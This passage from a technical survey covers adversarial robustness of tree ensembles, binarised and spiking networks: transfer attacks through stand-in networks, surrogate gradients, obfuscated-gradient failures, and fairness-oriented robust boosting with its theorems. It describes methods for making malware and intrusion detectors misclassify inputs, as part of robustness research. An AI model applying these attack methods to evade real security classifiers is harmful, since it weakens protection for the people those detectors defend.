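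*FOCUS* (2019), a method for finding counterfactual explanations, takes its gradient from the sigmoid version of the ensemble but uses the real ensemble to check whether the prediction has changed. The search therefore doesn't stop at an input that changes only the approximation's prediction.

An attacker without access to the trees can train a separate neural network and use it to craft attacks. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) attacks a random forest this way, using an image-style network. The method assumes that models trained on similar data tend to divide the inputs in similar ways, and its success varies widely.

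*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, November 2026) tested this approach on a malware detector, a forest of 200 trees. The network trained on the forest's predictions was much less accurate than the forest (74.0% compared with 88.2%). The one-step attack made the forest misclassify up to 52.9% of test files, and PGD up to 45.2%. About 12 percentage points of each figure are files that the forest misclassified without any attack.

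PGD may have transferred to the forest less well than the one-step attack because its changes were 21% shorter on average and probably crossed fewer thresholds. The one-step attack moves every feature by the full budget. This explanation is simpler than Alevcan and colleagues' conclusion that PGD fits the peculiarities of the stand-in network too closely, which their transfer scores don't support. Each score is the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the network. Dividing the forest success rates by these scores gives a success rate of about 66% on the network for both attacks at every budget, so PGD doesn't appear to have gained anything there.

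Transfer was much rarer in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks of lookup tables that read each pixel as one or more bits. The one-step attack fooled the stand-in on about 90% of digits. Of those adversarial examples, 3.9% also fooled the lookup network when it used one bit per pixel, and 23.6% did when it used six. More bits mean more thresholds that a small change can cross. With one bit, an iterative attack transferred 8.7% of the time, more often than the one-step attack, which is the reverse of the malware result.

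A continuous model can also generate the attacks in a retraining loop, but if few of them transfer to the tree, the loop can stop early with most of the tree's weaknesses still in place.

### Straight-through gradients

Each unit in a binarised neural network applies a step function, outputting one of two values depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. This makes the networks fast and compact. The standard way to train them is straight-through estimation, which uses the real step to compute the output but treats the step as having a slope of 1 when computing gradients.

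On the one-split tree, this made-up gradient points PGD in the right direction. At 0.45, the loss rises with the output at a rate of 0.269, and the method assumes that the output rises with the input. PGD with steps of 0.01 therefore moves right and crosses the threshold after five steps.

The method fails on the two-split tree. The step up at 0.505 contributes a slope of 1 and the step down at 0.515 contributes −1, so they cancel and the attack doesn't move. A made-up slope that shrinks with distance from the threshold, such as 1 − tanh²(*r*) at distance *r*, gives the nearer step more weight. The total is then positive, and the same PGD attack reaches the harmful cell at 0.51.

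Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, measured how much this choice matters. They trained binarised networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, then used a logic solver to find the exact worst-case accuracy. The hard cut-off in the table passes the gradient unchanged within a distance of 1 of the threshold and blocks it beyond that. The adaptive version uses 1 − tanh²(α*r*) and resets α before each pass through the data to make PGD as successful as possible.

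| Made-up gradient | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | True worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.1% |
| tanh slope | 38.8% | 25.0% | 14.7% |
| Adaptive tanh slope | 35.2% | 24.7% | 20.1% |
| Adaptive, plus examples from the solver | 35.0% | 26.4% | 22.6% |

The first three networks look almost equally robust under PGD, but the exact check shows that the true accuracy of the third is nearly twice that of the first. In the last row, during the final ten passes, the solver supplied adversarial examples whenever PGD failed to find them. Made-up gradients can therefore produce real robustness, but the training attack needs to be strong. A gap between PGD accuracy and true accuracy can remain even with the adaptive slope. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, a smaller network had 80.7% accuracy under PGD but a true worst-case accuracy of 66.4%.

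The same idea works for trees. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* trains trees with hard splits in the forward calculation and a differentiable split function in the backward one. The trained tree already has hard splits, so it loses nothing when frozen. But the gradient used in training is not the gradient of the tree's loss, so the convergence theorems don't cover this method. The mismatch also affects training without an attacker, and researchers were still working on corrections in 2026. For example, *SURGE* (2026) adds an auxiliary branch to binarised networks that compensates for the mismatch.

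### When missing gradients look like robustness

Approximate gradients are also useful for attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven appeared robust because gradient attacks could not get useful gradients from them. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Where a defence contained a step function or another part without a useful gradient, the attacks ran that part unchanged in the forward pass and replaced it with a smooth approximation only in the backward pass. Using the approximation in both passes was often much less effective, which is a reason to prefer the FOCUS design to a fully smoothed model.

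Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is failing for lack of gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attacks that don't use the model's gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring the success rate to 100%.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

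When PGD starts from the original point, its attack on the one-split tree clearly shows the last three signs. It fails at every budget, even though a quarter of random points between 0.35 and 0.55 fool the tree.

Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, shows the effect of training against such an attack. It converts each pixel into a row of bits, one per threshold, so a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A CIFAR-10 network trained against an attack designed for these bits had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. Adversarial examples made for a different network lowered this to 67%, a warning sign. Athalye and colleagues' attack lowered it to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that ordinary adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The step functions had weakened the attack used in training, which left the network less robust.

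Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, suspected that unusually large output scores, as well as the step function, were hiding the gradient in binarised networks. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, confirmed that vanishing gradients made such networks look robust. Under PGD with 20 restarts on CIFAR-10, a binarised network kept 59.3% accuracy, while an ordinary network of the same design kept 0%.

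If the correct class leads by a score of 40, the network's probability for it rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. Multiplying all scores by 0.05 reduces the lead to 2 and restores the gradient without changing any prediction. Gupta and Ajanthan chose scaling factors for each network, and their attacks then succeeded almost every time. Before the rescaling, larger budgets had still raised PGD's success rate, so one of the warning signs was absent. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this to PGD's random starting point.

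Spiking neural networks raise the same question. Their units send a pulse when an accumulated signal passes a threshold, and training again uses a made-up gradient, called a surrogate gradient. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that some undefended spiking networks withstood attacks about as well as several specialised defences, and links this to gradients that are mostly zero. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by contrast, an undefended network kept only 5.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after a one-step attack. The paper attributes this to units whose signal lies close to the threshold, where a small change can switch the pulse on or off.

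Such results depend on the surrogate gradient the attacker chooses. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attackers commonly reuse the surrogate from training, which may make the attack ineffective, so it tries several surrogates in turn until one succeeds. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) instead adapts the surrogate to each unit's accumulated signal so the gradient doesn't vanish.

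The warning signs can also have other causes, such as PGD steps that are too small. Rajhans and Khawarev tested an ordinary neural network, which has gradients, on intrusion detection and found that a one-step attack did more damage than PGD. Average accuracy was 0.713 under the one-step attack and 0.761 under PGD with ten steps of 0.01. With steps of 0.1, PGD became the stronger attack and accuracy fell to 0.674.

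Some researchers still present zero gradients as protection. *Soft Learning* (2026), which combines several kinds of model, proves a theorem of "partial adversarial immunity" for trees and other step functions. The theorem assumes that the change is small enough to keep the input in its cell, where the output is constant by definition. The proof also states that gradient attacks get no signal from these models, but the paper acknowledges that transfer attacks and repeated-query attacks remain possible. The theorem's assumption fails for the 52-euro payment in the earlier example, which an attacker can lower past the threshold without using a gradient.

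## Restricting the adversary to observed data

Calzavara and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a list of one representative for each cell within reach. Vargo and colleagues used an even simpler list, the training examples. They wanted individual fairness, meaning that a model treats similar people similarly, so their adversary searches the list for similar people whom the model treats differently.

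### Moving probability between people

The method needs a fair metric, which measures how far apart two people are while ignoring differences that should not affect the decision. For census data, Vargo and colleagues built one that ignores gender, race and the weighted combination of other features that best predicts gender. Two people who differ only in gender or race are therefore at distance zero. The weighted combination predicts gender correctly for nearly 80% of people, largely because the data record whether someone is a husband or a wife.

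The adversary starts with probability 1/*n* on each of the *n* training examples and may shift probability from one person's features to another's. The probability moved times the squared fair distance, summed over all shifts, may not exceed a transport budget *B*. Unlike ε, which limits the change to each example separately, *B* limits an average, so the adversary can use all of it on a few people.

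When the adversary moves probability from one training input to another, the label moves with it. If it moves an applicant who repaid a loan to the features of one who defaulted, the model has to predict repayment for those features. The adversary therefore needs each training input with both possible labels, for a total of 2*n points.

Let *R<sub>ij</sub>* be the loss at person *i*'s features with person *j*'s label, and *C<sub>ij</sub>* the squared fair distance between them. The adversary chooses how much probability Π<sub>*ij*</sub> to move from *j* to *i*:

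$$\max_{\Pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} R_{ij}\Pi_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij}=\tfrac1n\ \text{for every } j,\qquad \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\Pi_{ij}\le B$$

This is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve exactly. It depends on the model only through the losses *R<sub>ij</sub>*, so it works the same way for a tree as for a neural network.

The solution is a worst-case distribution *P*\*, which gives the new probability of each input and label. Danskin's theorem then supplies the slope of the worst-case loss *L* with respect to each *prediction*:

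$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x_i)} = \sum_{y} P^*(x_i,y)\,\frac{\partial \ell(f(x_i),y)}{\partial f(x_i)}$$

Gradient boosting needs these slopes to fit its next tree. In practice, Vargo and colleagues use XGBoost to add one tree, fitted to the 2*n* labelled points weighted by *P*\*, and then solve the linear program again for the enlarged model.

### Three loan applicants

This example has three applicants and a tree with a single split, on neighbourhood. The fair distance is the difference in credit score, scaled from 0 to 1, and the loss is logistic.

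| Applicant | Neighbourhood | Credit score | Label | Model's output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mostly white | 0.7 | +1 (repaid) | +1 | 0.313 |
| B | Mostly nonwhite | 0.6 | +1 (repaid) | −1 | 1.313 |
| C | Mostly nonwhite | 0.4 | −1 (defaulted) | −1 | 0.313 |

The average loss is 0.647. The adversary can raise it by moving probability from A to B, because the model rejects someone with B's features who would repay. Each unit of probability moved raises the loss by 1, and the squared distance between A and B is 0.01. Moving C's default to A's features raises the loss by the same amount per unit, but the squared distance is 0.09, nine times as large.

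With a budget of *B* = 0.0025, the best plan moves three quarters of A's probability, or 0.25, to B. The worst-case loss is 0.647 + 0.25 = 0.897.

| Applicant | Probability after the attack | Slope in ordinary boosting | Slope in fair boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.083 | −0.090 | −0.022 |
| B | 0.583 | −0.244 | −0.426 |
| C | 0.333 | +0.090 | +0.090 |

A negative slope means a higher output would lower the loss. Fair boosting thus pushes the next tree 1.75 times as hard to raise B's output, and only a quarter as hard to raise A's, which is already high. If the budget rises above 0.0033, the adversary has moved all of A's probability and starts to move C's.

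Vargo and colleagues drew a larger example of the same kind, with 125 people from mostly white neighbourhoods and 25 from mostly nonwhite ones. Ordinary boosting set a much higher credit-score cut-off for people from the mostly nonwhite neighbourhoods, while fair boosting set about the same cut-off for both groups.

### Solving the program for thousands of people

The linear program has *n*² variables, or about 1.3 billion for the 36,177 training examples in the census data. An equivalent problem, the dual, has only one variable, a price η per unit of squared distance:

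$$\min_{\eta\ge0}\ \Big[\eta B + \frac1n\sum_{j}\max_i\,(R_{ij}-\eta C_{ij})\Big]$$

For a fixed η, each person's probability moves to the observed data point where the loss minus η times the transport cost is highest. This resembles Sinha and colleagues' penalised attack, with η in place of γ, but here the maximum always exists because there are finitely many points to choose from.

In the three-applicant example, the best penalty weight is 100. At that weight, moving A to B gains 1 and incurs a penalty of 1, so moving A and leaving A in place are tied. The exact solution moves three quarters of A's probability. Vargo and colleagues' fast algorithm picks one of the tied options at random and moves everything there, so it either makes no attack or makes one that uses 0.0033 and exceeds the budget. They acknowledge that they don't know how good this approximation is in general. With thousands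 of people, one person's share matters much less, but the fair metric creates many ties because it puts many people at distance zero.

Training 200 trees on the census data took an average of 24 minutes with a graphics processor. Ordinary boosting built 1,000 trees in under three and a half minutes without one.

### Experiments on credit, income and reoffending

The experiments used three standard datasets. The protected attribute was age in the data on German credit applicants, and gender and race in both the census data and COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. The comparison includes projection, which deletes the protected directions from the data before ordinary boosting.

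Consistency is the share of people in the test set whose predicted class stays the same when an attribute changes. The attribute is personal status (which combines gender and marital status) for the credit data, relationship for the census data, where husband becomes wife, and gender for COMPAS. The group gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model correctly identifies members of a class, and the table reports the larger of the gaps for the two classes. The groups are younger and older people for the credit data, and men and women for the others. Accuracy is averaged over the two classes for the credit and census data.

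| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Consistency | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Ordinary boosting | 72.3% | 92.0% | 31.0 points |
| German credit | Projection | 69.8% | 96.0% | 18.8 points |
| German credit | Fair boosting | 71.5% | 97.4% | 18.5 points |
| Census income | Ordinary boosting | 84.4% | 94.2% | 20.0 points |
| Census income | Projection | 78.7% | 88.1% | 7.9 points |
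| Census income | Fair boosting | 81.5% | 94.4% | 14.6 points |
| COMPAS | Ordinary boosting | 67.7% | 94.4% | 22.3 points |
| COMPAS | Projection | 67.1% | 87.3% | 18.9 points |
| COMPAS | Fair boosting | 65.2% | 100.0% | 12.4 points |

Fair boosting was 0.8 to 2.9 percentage points less accurate than ordinary boosting, but it reduced the group gap on all three datasets. Its effect on consistency was less uniform. On the census data, swapping husband and wife changed about as many predictions as it did with ordinary boosting, but consistency when gender and race were changed rose from 91.3% to 95.7%.

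Deleting protected information was not a reliable substitute. On the census data, it made predictions more sensitive to the words "husband" and "wife", probably because the model relied more on what remained of those features.

SenSR, an earlier method with the same aim, trains neural networks and follows the gradient with respect to the input. On the census data, its gender gap of 8.7 points was smaller than fair boosting's, but its accuracy of 78.9% was lower. On COMPAS, the two methods were equally accurate, and fair boosting was slightly more consistent.

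The comparison slightly favours fair boosting. Vargo and colleagues tuned ordinary boosting for accuracy alone, but on the census data they chose the fair method's settings after looking at accuracy and fairness on test portions of the same dataset, then measured the results on new random splits. The German credit results are noisy because that dataset has only 1,000 people. The age gap under ordinary boosting had a standard deviation of 15.9 points across ten splits.

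### The training loop can converge

Vargo and colleagues prove that fair boosting reaches the lowest possible worst-case loss on the training data. Their theorem treats the model as a list of *n* predictions, one per training example. It assumes that the loss is convex and smooth in these predictions, and that each new tree points well enough in the downhill direction. Specifically, the cosine of the angle between the tree's outputs and the negative gradient must never fall below some δ > 0. With a suitable step size, each round then lowers the loss by at least

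$$L(f_t)-L(f_{t+1})\ \ge\ \frac{\delta^2}{2\omega}\,\lVert\nabla L(f_t)\rVert^2$$

where ω is the smoothness constant. The loss can't fall below zero, so the total of these reductions is finite and the gradient must shrink to zero. Because the loss is convex, a point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

As with leaf values, jumps in the model's response to the input don't matter here, but the condition on the trees can still fail. On the XOR data from earlier, the outputs of every one-split tree are orthogonal to the initial gradient, so boosting with such trees makes no progress.

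The proof also has a gap unrelated to the jumps in trees. It holds the worst-case distribution fixed when calculating the smoothness of *L*, but that distribution changes as the predictions change. Suppose a dataset contains two people who both repaid and differ only in gender. The adversary can move any amount of probability between them, so it puts all of it on whoever has the lower score, and *L* is the larger of their two losses. This function has a kink wherever the two scores are equal, which is where fair training should end up.

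*L* is still convex, as it is with tied leaf values, so the subgradient argument could replace the faulty step if the trees can approximate the subgradients closely enough and the step sizes shrink.

For COMPAS, where ties are especially common, Vargo and colleagues used another remedy, an entropy term that rewards the adversary for spreading probability out. This term makes the worst-case distribution unique and makes it change gradually with the predictions, which restores the smoothness the proof needs, although with a different constant.

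### The restricted search can miss a cell

A second theorem concerns whether a search among training examples is a good substitute for a search over all inputs. For *n* training examples, it bounds the difference between the restricted worst-case loss *L* and the worst-case loss *L<sub>r</sub>* of an unrestricted adversary on the whole population. Up to a constant factor, and with high probability,

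$$|L(f)-L_r(f)|\ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{n^{1/(2d)}}\left(\omega_2+\frac{2\,\omega_2 D}{\sqrt{B}}\right)+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

for all models *f* under consideration at once. Here *D* is the largest fair distance between any two inputs, and ω₂ is a Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the *input*. The theorem also assumes that the loss is bounded and that the data leave no region empty: every ball of radius *r* < 1 must hold at least a fixed multiple of *r<sup>d</sup>* of the population.

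The proof bounds the chance that no training example lies near the point where the unrestricted adversary would move a person. Suppose *n* is 10,000, *d* is 2, and every ball of radius 0.1 holds at least 1% of the population. The chance that a given ball contains no training example is then at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁴. The restricted adversary can therefore almost certainly move the person to a training example within 0.1 of the ideal point, and the Lipschitz constant limits how much lower the loss is there.

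This last step is the grid argument again, with training examples as the grid, and it fails for trees for the same reason.

In the two-tree ensemble from the section on exact search, the highest score, +2.5, occurs only where *x*₁ is at least 0.6 and *x*₂ is between 0.5 and 0.7. In a single tree, every leaf normally contains a training example, but this cell is an overlap of two leaves from different trees and may contain none. If it contains none, the restricted adversary would never find a score above +0.5. For an example labelled −1, it would find a loss of at most 0.97, while an unrestricted adversary could cause a loss of 2.58.

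More data helps with any one fixed ensemble. If the cell holds 1% of the population, the chance that 1,000 training examples all miss it is about 1 in 23,000. But the theorem has to cover every model that training might choose after seeing the data, and any finite training set leaves gaps where a tree ensemble can have a harmful cell. Fixing the possible thresholds in advance would help here too, because there would then be finitely many possible cells, and a growing sample eventually reaches each one that has positive probability.

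Because the Lipschitz assumption uses the fair metric, two people at distance zero must have exactly the same loss if they have the same label. The assumption therefore rules out any model that treats two people differently because of gender or race alone, which is one of the faults the method is supposed to find. The trained trees violate the assumption, since changing gender and race still altered 4.3% of fair boosting's predictions on the census data.

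The guarantee weakens quickly as the dimension *d* grows, even for models that meet the assumption. The table gives the factor *n*^(−1/(2*d*)), which the theorem multiplies by the Lipschitz constant and other terms.

| Training examples | *d* = 2 | *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

In ten dimensions, lowering the factor to 0.1 would take 10²⁰ examples. Vargo and colleagues argue that the effective dimension can be small because few attributes are protected. But the theorem defines *d* through balls in the fair metric, which measures distance in every direction except the protected ones, so excluding three directions out of 41 still leaves 38.

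They also propose a certificate of fairness for finished models, the difference between the restricted worst-case loss and the ordinary loss. In the three-applicant example, it is 0.25. A large difference is evidence of unfairness, since it comes from actual people. A small difference certifies a model only if the theorem applies, so it can't certify a hard tree as fair. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) instead studies how to verify the fairness of the trees themselves.

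### Why this does not stop an attacker

Vargo and colleagues state that their method doesn't harden a model against adversarial examples, because these are usually inputs outside the training set. An attacker deliberately looks for cells that contain no training data. The restriction matters less for fairness, because a lender's future applicants come from roughly the same population as past ones, so a cell that no past applicant occupied will rarely affect a future one.

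A finite search can also include unobserved examples. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a similar adversary with a transport budget for data whose features are all whole numbers. This adversary can also move probability to combinations of feature values that don't appear in the training data. If each feature has a limited range, the number of possible inputs is finite, but it grows exponentially with the number of features.

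### Continuous data instead of a continuous model

Another convergence result does cover step functions, because it assumes continuity of the data instead of the model. In *Uniform convergence of adversarially robust classifiers*, Morris and Murray (2025) study the best possible robust classifier when the whole population is known. Each classifier labels inputs 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Under attack, a classifier's error is its ordinary error plus the probability that a point is classified correctly but lies within ε of the region's border.

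Without an attacker, the best classifier gives each input its more likely label. This is the Bayes classifier. Morris and Murray prove that the best robust classifiers approach it as ε shrinks to zero. A one-dimensional example shows how. Suppose 80% of examples belong to class 0 and follow a normal distribution with mean −1, while the rest belong to class 1 and have mean +1, both with standard deviation 1. The best threshold against an attacker with budget ε < 1 is

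$$b(\varepsilon)=\frac{\log 4}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

It is 0.693 without an attack, 0.700 for ε = 0.01, 0.770 for ε = 0.1 and 1.386 for ε = 0.5. The classifier jumps from 0 to 1 in every case, but the jump moves steadily towards the Bayes threshold as ε increases.

Morris and Murray measure the difference between two regions by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point in either region to the other region. Earlier results showed only that the volume on which the classifiers disagree shrinks, at least along some sequence of budgets. A region could therefore still include a tiny piece far from the region it should match, like the narrow cell of the two-split tree. Convergence in Hausdorff distance rules this out within any bounded part of the input space.

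The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the best robust classifier assigns label 1 to some point deep inside a region where class 0 is clearly more likely. Changing the label to 0 throughout a ball around that point cannot lower the error under attack, because the classifier is already the best. Applying this to smaller and smaller balls shows that the inputs from which an attacker can reach the mislabeled region fill a volume of at most order ε^(*d*+1) near the point, where *d* is the number of features. But an attacker can reach even a single point from anywhere in a ball of radius ε, whose volume is of order ε^*d*. These bounds contradict each other for small ε, so the mislabeled point can't exist.

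The theorem has several conditions:

- The probability densities of both classes are continuous and bounded.
- The distance comes from a norm, such as the box or straight-line distance, and the attacker's change is strictly smaller than ε.
- The Bayes classifier is essentially unique. If the classes are equally likely throughout some area, the theorem guarantees only that the robust classifiers end up between the largest and smallest Bayes classifiers.

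Suppose the difference between the two class densities, each weighted by how common its class is, also changes at a nonzero rate across the Bayes border. Then the distance shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of ε^(1/(*d*+2)). Morris and Murray expect the true rate to be proportional to ε, which fits the example. When ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the threshold's distance from 0.693 falls by a factor of 11, while the proven rate gives a factor of only about 2.

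The result extends to a milder adversary, who succeeds only if more than a given share of the nearby inputs have the other label. Nobody has proved that best classifiers exist in this case. If they do, the theorem describes them only up to sets of zero volume.

These results don't provide a way to train a tree. The theorem concerns ideal classifiers for a known population and perturbation budgets that shrink to zero, so it doesn't establish how close a tree grown on 10,000 examples comes to the best robust classifier for ε = 0.3. Tabular data can also violate the theorem's first condition, because a categorical feature such as occupation has no continuous density.
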